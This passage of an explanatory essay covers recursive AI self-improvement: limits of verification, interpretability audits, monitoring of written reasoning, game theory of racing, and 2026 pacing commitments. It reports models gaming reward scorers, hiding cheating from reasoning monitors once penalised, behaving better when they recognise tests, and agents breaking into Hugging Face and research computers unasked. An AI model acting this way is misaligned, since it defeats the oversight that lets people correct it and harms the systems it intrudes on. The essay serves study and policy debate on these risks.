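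People therefore have to judge alignment from indirect evidence, which is a fuzzy task. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that as AI agents write more of the safety assessments, the assessments may drift towards concepts that people don't recognise. This may make alignment even harder to judge.

Some useful properties can be stated exactly. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved such properties for small neural networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. For example, they proved that a network would never give certain advice when another aircraft was in a given range of positions. Each network had only 300 of the artificial neurons that make such proofs hard, and the work grows very quickly as networks get larger.

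### What Rice's theorem rules out

No method can check every program for a property, even an exactly stated one, if the property concerns what a program does and some programs have it while others lack it. Henry Gordon Rice proved this in the early 1950s.

The argument builds on Alan Turing's proof that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop. If one could, somebody could write a program that asked it about itself and then did the opposite. Now suppose that a perfect checker could tell whether any program will ever delete a user's files. Take any program P that we want to know about, and write a new program Q as follows:

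1. Q runs P in a sealed space where P can't touch the files.
2. If P stops, Q deletes the files.

Q deletes the files exactly when P stops, so we could find out whether P stops by running the checker on Q. Turing showed that no method can do this for every program. The perfect checker therefore can't exist.

A language model with fixed weights and a limit on its output always stops, so in principle people could test it on every possible prompt. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10^4,699 prompts that are 1,000 pieces long. An agent that can write and run its own programs, with no limit on time or memory, is closer to the general case covered by Rice's theorem.

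The theorem rules out a checker that works on all programs, including ones written to defeat it. People can still build a particular program together with a proof about it, and refuse to run any program that lacks such a proof. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues presented seL4, the core of an operating system, with a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of code match an exact description of what it should do. The proof is about 200,000 lines long and took some 20 person-years.

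AI systems that can write millions of lines of proof could greatly reduce the work people must do to verify a program. An intermediate system might write a program and its proof together. People would then read the statement being proved and run a proof checker that they built themselves. The Löbian obstacle does not arise here, because the fixed checker examines each proof and nobody has to trust the system's proofs in general.

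This approach suits the code around a model better than the model itself, whose weights come from training. A company could prove that an agent's software never sends a payment above $100, whatever the model decides, just as the chess engineer can block illegal moves. The proof would not show that the payments were wise, or that the agent couldn't do damage with many small ones.

### Looking inside a model

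People can look in a model's internal activity for evidence of properties that nobody can state exactly. Interpretability research studies how a model's calculations produce its behaviour. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model's activity first represented Texas and then led to Austin. When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that they had found a real step in its reasoning.

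They also asked the model how it had added 36 and 59. It described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, but its internal activity followed a quite different procedure. A model's explanation of itself is therefore not a substitute for inspection. Inspection is also limited, since their inspection method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether such tools could expose a hidden aim. They trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score AI answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong. Three teams found the aim, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the task to AI agents. A single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and the rate rose to 42% when another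 agent combined the findings of many investigations.

The agents show that AI systems can do some of this inspection, which matters if models arrive faster than people can study them. But the researchers had planted the aim, so the investigators knew there was something to find. In a real audit, the model may have no fault, and auditors who find nothing cannot tell whether they missed one.

Inspection can also help with models that behave well because they recognise a test. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising tests, and the model misbehaved more in some tests. But Google DeepMind researchers found that a popular tool for separating a model's activity into concepts was worse than a much simpler method at spotting harmful requests, and they gave the tool lower priority.

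Simple methods may also capture only part of a complicated trait, as they did with the letter-counting skill that one model passed to another. A hidden plan might be even harder to recognise, especially if it involved concepts that people have no name for.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is much easier to read than billions of weights. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used one model to watch another for cheating on coding tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the written reasoning, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions and final answers.

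A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Monitoring the reasoning works better when a task is so hard that the model has to write out its working, because it then can't easily leave out the steps that would reveal what it is doing.

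Training can also make the reasoning less informative. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise a model's written reasoning.

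A company that wants to use a model's written reasoning as evidence therefore has to avoid training the model to make that reasoning look good. This is harder in a chain of models, because a successor trained on an older model's reasoning may copy its omissions. A model could also start to reason in terms that people can't follow, without hiding anything. Conitzer cites a story by Yudkowsky and Soares in which an AI's thoughts drift into something like a different language, with different content, and so get past safeguards meant to detect bad thoughts.

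### Whether human understanding has a limit

People disagree about whether such thoughts could be permanently beyond human understanding. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argued that people can understand anything that can be explained. Any general-purpose computer can run any program, given enough time and memory, and he thinks human minds are universal in a similar way because people can create new explanations without a fixed limit. If he is right, a greater mind could differ from ours only in speed and memory, and people can add to both with computers.

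The philosopher Colin McGinn took the opposite view in 1989. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that thing. Monkeys, for example, can never understand what an electron is. McGinn thought it would be surprising if human brains, which also evolved, had no such limits, and he suggested that humans cannot understand the link between brain and consciousness.

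McGinn's comparison with monkeys is weaker than it looks, because monkeys have no writing or mathematics with which to extend their thinking. His view is also hard to test, since a problem people can never solve looks like one they have not solved yet. But Deutsch's argument does not show that someone who can follow an explanation will understand it. A person could carry out every step of a language model's arithmetic with pencil and paper, given an impractically long time, and still not know why the model gave its answer.

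Conitzer doubts that human understanding is universal. He suggests that quantum physics may already be at the limit of what people can grasp intuitively, even though they can predict the results of its experiments. In his analogy, an alien with poor intuition about ordinary mechanics might predict every experiment correctly and still never think of the wheel. If he is right, people might predict and verify a great deal about a mind and still miss most of what it could do.

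He distinguishes three levels of what might happen if recursive self-improvement took off:

| Level | What the AI would be like | What people could still follow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A much stronger version of today's AI, acting mainly in the digital world | Its reasoning and most of its effects |
| 2 | AI that also acts directly in the physical world, for example by running factories of robots | Its reasoning, which still uses terms people understand |
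| 3 | AI that conceives of the world in a fundamentally different way | Some of the effects, but not what is really going on |

At the third level, even an AI that wanted people's opinion could not get a useful one. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it would rather have dinner or go to the park, but these preferences hardly help the family choose a country. He knows of no good argument that the second level is likely but the third is not, and he is not sure anyone has thought much about which to expect.

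At the third level, people could still verify properties, but only those they could state in their own terms. They might check that a power station stayed below a certain temperature or that the food supply had not fallen, but they could not check for a danger they had no concept of.

Even if Deutsch is right, understanding takes time. Experts needed only days to simplify the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but a person reading ten pages a day would need more than 16 years to read the estimated 60,000 pages of the Riemann proof. In that time, a company that builds a successor every few months would have finished dozens of them. Even if its engineers could eventually understand every system, they might not understand any of them in time to decide whether to build the next.

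## Whether to start, limit or stop recursive design

A company that can't understand its newest system in time must still decide whether to let it help build the next one. The leading AI companies argued about this publicly in 2026. Few of their leaders defended going as fast as possible, but critics wanted firmer limits than the companies offered, and some wanted a complete stop.

### The case for going ahead

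Kelly wanted intermediate minds because some problems may be too hard for people alone. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has the more practical reason that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Delay would therefore mean more deaths. But the benefit of recursive design is only the time it saves. If AI working under human researchers would find a cure by 2034, and AI that designs its own successors would find it by 2032, people have to weigh the two years saved against the added risk.

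Supporters also expect recursive design to help with safety. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) explains that the company is building an automated researcher partly because it could help solve alignment. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, adds that alignment has generally advanced together with AI as a whole. For example, developers could not monitor a model's written reasoning until they had models that reasoned in writing. Amodei similarly thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He argues for slowing down now, because researchers finally have models worth studying.

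Pachocki thinks defence is the best argument for training much smarter models quickly. Attackers will have powerful AI, so defenders may need better models to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents in real time. He warns that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. Defenders can use existing models to find and fix security holes, so the argument supports recursive design only if attackers would otherwise get ahead.

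The remaining argument is about who leads. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping AI development would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic also warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. This is a better argument for having a lead than for using it to go faster. A company six months ahead could spend three of those months on tests and still be ahead. Any company could also make this argument, because each can believe that it is the careful one.

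### The case against

Ord gives several reasons why recursive self-improvement might be extremely dangerous. One is that it would probably speed up the development of new abilities more than it would speed up safety research, discussion within the company or society's response. Suppose a safety study takes six months. If a company builds a new model every six months, the results arrive in time for the next one, but if it builds one every month, it will have built six newer models by the time the study is finished.

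People might also lose the chance to learn from moderately capable systems. If a company makes four large improvements a year and releases a model after each, the public can see what harm each model does before the next arrives. If it makes 16 improvements a year and still releases four models, each release is four improvements beyond the last, and nobody outside the company has seen the three versions in between.

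Faster progress makes a lead harder to close. If progress becomes four times as fast for everyone, a rival six months behind trails by what used to be two years of progress. Ord thinks this makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. It also weakens the argument for having a careful company in the lead, because companies with more to lose by coming second have more reason to skip safety checks.

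Some mistakes would be impossible to undo, because switching off a model on a company's own machines does not remove the copies running on other people's. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to attack it. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is his judgement, not a measured forecast.

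Critics differ on what should be done. Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Anthony Aguirre, president of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, calls fully autonomous self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity" in the Associated Press' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive*, his colleague Brakel (2026) asks governments to press for immediate limits until research has made the process safe, as the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had urged. Yudkowsky and Soares want a long halt, which would also give people time to enhance human intelligence.

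OpenAI accepts much of this case and says it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement with aligned systems. Pachocki writes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. One of his reasons is that OpenAI's tests show written reasoning becoming a less reliable way to monitor its models. So the two sides agree on many of the dangers and disagree mainly about whether slowing down is enough.

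### Conitzer's game

In October 2026, Conitzer attended an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, where some people described the choice to start recursive self-improvement as a Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each side does better by making a certain choice whatever the other does, yet if both make it, both end up worse off than if neither had. Others rejected the comparison, so Conitzer worked out when it holds.

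In his game, two parties each decide whether to start. A party that starts gains a benefit of 1, which the other party does not share. Each start also causes expected damage r to each party, so if both start, each party's expected damage is 2r. The table gives one party's payoff.

| Damage from each start | Both start | Only this party starts | Only the other starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
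| r | 1 − 2r | 1 − r | −r | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 3/4 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 3/2 | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

Starting changes a party's payoff by 1 − r, whatever the other party does. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma only when r is between 1/2 and 1. When r is 3/4, for example, each party gains 0.25 by starting, but each loses 0.5 if both start. When r is 1/4, both parties start and both are better off than if neither had. When r is 3/2, starting hurts the party that does it, so neither should start even if the other does. Conitzer says most people at the event would have put r well above 3/2.

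The result changes if a second process adds no damage, perhaps because either all such processes end in disaster or none do. If both parties start, each then gets 1 − r instead of 1 − 2r. Suppose r is 3/2. A party that expects the other to start will also start, because it loses 0.5 by starting and 1.5 by holding back. If it expects the other to hold back, it will hold back too, because it gets 0 by doing so and −0.5 by starting. This makes the game a Stag Hunt, in which both starting and neither starting are stable, but both parties prefer that neither starts.

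Conitzer compares AI companies to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, a candle lit by either neighbour will burn down the whole building. A neighbour who is sure the other will light candles may as well enjoy some too. He suggests that the neighbours could get into this situation by habit, if they had always burned tiny candles and then shops sold only large ones. AI companies are similarly used to everyone pressing ahead with less dangerous methods.

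Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between these two extremes. If a second start adds half as much damage as the first, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when r is between 2/3 and 1, and a Stag Hunt when r is between 1 and 2. When r is above 2, neither party should start.

The type of game determines what an agreement needs. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each party gains by breaking its promise, so the agreement needs penalties. In a Stag Hunt, a party that is sure the other has held back has no reason to start, so reliable inspection could be enough. But the parties may disagree about r. If the damage is not cumulative, an optimistic party that thinks r is 1/4 will start whatever the other does, and a neighbour that thinks r is 3/2 then does better to start as well.

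Conitzer's payoffs leave out the fear of being left behind, which has a similar effect. In his original game with r at 5/4, neither party should start. But if a party loses another 0.5 when only its rival starts, it gets −1.75 by holding back alone and −1.5 by joining in, so it joins in if it expects the rival to start. A race can therefore begin even when both parties know that starting does them more harm than good.

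### Why a working group could not agree on conditions

Conitzer also joined a working group at the FAR.AI event that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. The group's leader wanted specific, achievable conditions. One person refused to take part because he could not imagine any reasonable list. The others were sceptical too, but over two sessions they filled a spreadsheet with conditions, many of which might be necessary at the same time.

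The conditions had little in common. Some were fairly concrete, such as first fixing weaknesses in computer security, while others were as demanding as a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI with the good of humanity. One, which Conitzer does not think was a joke, was that the resulting AI must not take over most of the universe by sending out space probes.

Part of the trouble was that people meant different things by recursive self-improvement. It could mean that some steps still need people, which already seems true today, or that people only supply hardware and approve proposals. Conitzer thinks the deeper reason was that they imagined different outcomes, which he sorts into three levels. Better computer security would help a great deal against a stronger version of today's AI, much less against AI that builds its own factories, and perhaps not at all against AI that thinks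 in ways people can't follow. His own first condition is that people have a clear way of thinking about which of these to expect.

Anyone who proposes a condition on recursive design should probably say which outcome it is meant to prevent. Otherwise a company could meet a long list of conditions and still be unprepared for what happens.

### What each limit would have to measure

Ord lists several possible restrictions, including monthly caps on capability, pauses at set levels, human control and bans on certain methods. A cap needs a scale for capability, and analyses that use the same scale can still produce very different results. METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on which reasonable analysis was used. Under a cap of 1.5 times the old rate, Anthropic would be well within the limit by the lowest estimate and at almost twice the limit by the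 highest. The cap would also have to cover unreleased models, since a company could otherwise improve its systems in private while releasing them slowly.

A waiting period is easier to measure than a capability score because it only requires counting days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Anthropic's commitment of 30 November. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the wait could become longer. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

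A fixed wait between generations slows a fast process more than a slow one. If a generation takes 120 days, a 14-day wait makes it 12% longer. If a generation takes 30 days, the same wait makes it 47% longer, and a 90-day wait makes it four times as long. If all the other work became almost instant, a 14-day wait would still allow 26 generations a year, while a 90-day wait would allow four.

Häggström finds the 14-day offer almost laughably small. He had compared Amodei's first proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He now thinks slowing to 85 km/h would have been a more accurate comparison. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might reach the level that concerns him, in which case the waits would add only 84 days. The company can also keep working with older models during each wait. Leike noted that alignment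 research and ordinary machine learning research involve much of the same daily work. The stated purpose of a new model's work might therefore not be enough to show which kind of research it was doing, so inspectors would have to read records of what the model did.

A pause at a set capability level needs a test that shows when a model has reached it. Anthropic says a credible pause must also specify what lifts it and who decides. A pause that covers one model can shift most of its computing power to others, so inspectors would have to measure the company's total use. After discovering in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research computers, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August, it added restrictions after early evidence that its model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. In the reinforcement learning work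 that OpenAI analysed, the computing power given to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, but the amount for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the reduction. Those figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%.

If people are required to make a decision, there should be evidence that they are really making it. OpenAI says people still decide whether to scale, pause or release a system. But by mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday in the research organisation. If reviewers approve 990 of 1,000 proposals, the proposals may be good or the reviewers may not be reading them. An inspector could find out by adding some proposals with known faults and counting how many the reviewers reject.

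A ban on certain methods needs a definition that separates them from normal work. John Thickstun of Cornell University told the Associated Press that researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. A ban on all AI help would forbid this. If the ban covered only fully autonomous design, a company could get round it by having someone click "approve" at each step. A narrower rule, such as one forbidding AI agents to start large training runs, would be easier to check because inspectors could look at whether a person or an agent had started each run.

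### Why an international pause is hard to verify

An international pause would require several well-funded companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to know that the others had stopped. Anthropic explains that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and that their inputs have many other uses. A company that secretly continued could take the lead, so the temptation to cheat would be strong. Governments have verified compliance with agreements on other dangerous technologies, such as the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but they took decades to build the necessary systems and trust.

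Counting chips would not show whether a data centre is using them to answer customers' questions or to train a successor. A limit on the size of training runs would also miss many models. For example, a pause on runs above 10²⁶ operations would not have stopped most of the Claude models released in 2026. Brakel wants governments to invest in hardware that can verify how chips are being used, so that the United States and China could eventually make a deal.

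Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each AI company with access similar to that of employees, as some bank supervisors do. They could see unreleased models and check promises about pace. This would work at companies that let evaluators in, but it can't reveal a secret project in a country that refuses them. Anthropic could pause on its own immediately, but it argues that this would mostly change which company was ahead.

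### Commitments and demands by early December 2026

In June, Anthropic asked AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown, according to *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The company said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who agreed. In March, Musk had said that Grok, his company's model, might be improving itself without people by the end of 2026 and no later than 2027.

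Under "pacing," Amodei says, companies would continue to train models but take enough time to make them safe. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the researcher Daniel Eth describes a pause as stepping on the brakes, and pacing as declining to attach a rocket engine to the car. A company can therefore support pacing and still develop AI faster than it did a few years ago.

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but says this does not mean it should necessarily pursue rapid recursive self-improvement. It says the decision to go further should depend on people's ability to keep control and on informed democratic choices. Pachocki wants governments to require a certain level of safety before development continues, and expects voluntary slowdowns to become common until they do. Google DeepMind's public commitment is less detailed. Hassabis agreed in a social media post that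 a slower pace is needed, but the post did not commit the company to any particular limit.

President Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These steps could make it easier to check what the companies are doing, but none limits how fast they can develop AI.

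On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects enough acceleration. Anthropic said it had relied on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen current models do. A forecast lets a company act before the danger arrives, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a test result. On 30 November, Anthropic announced the 14-day wait. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also delayed its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work.

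On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. A victory would bind only the companies sued, so developers in other countries could continue.
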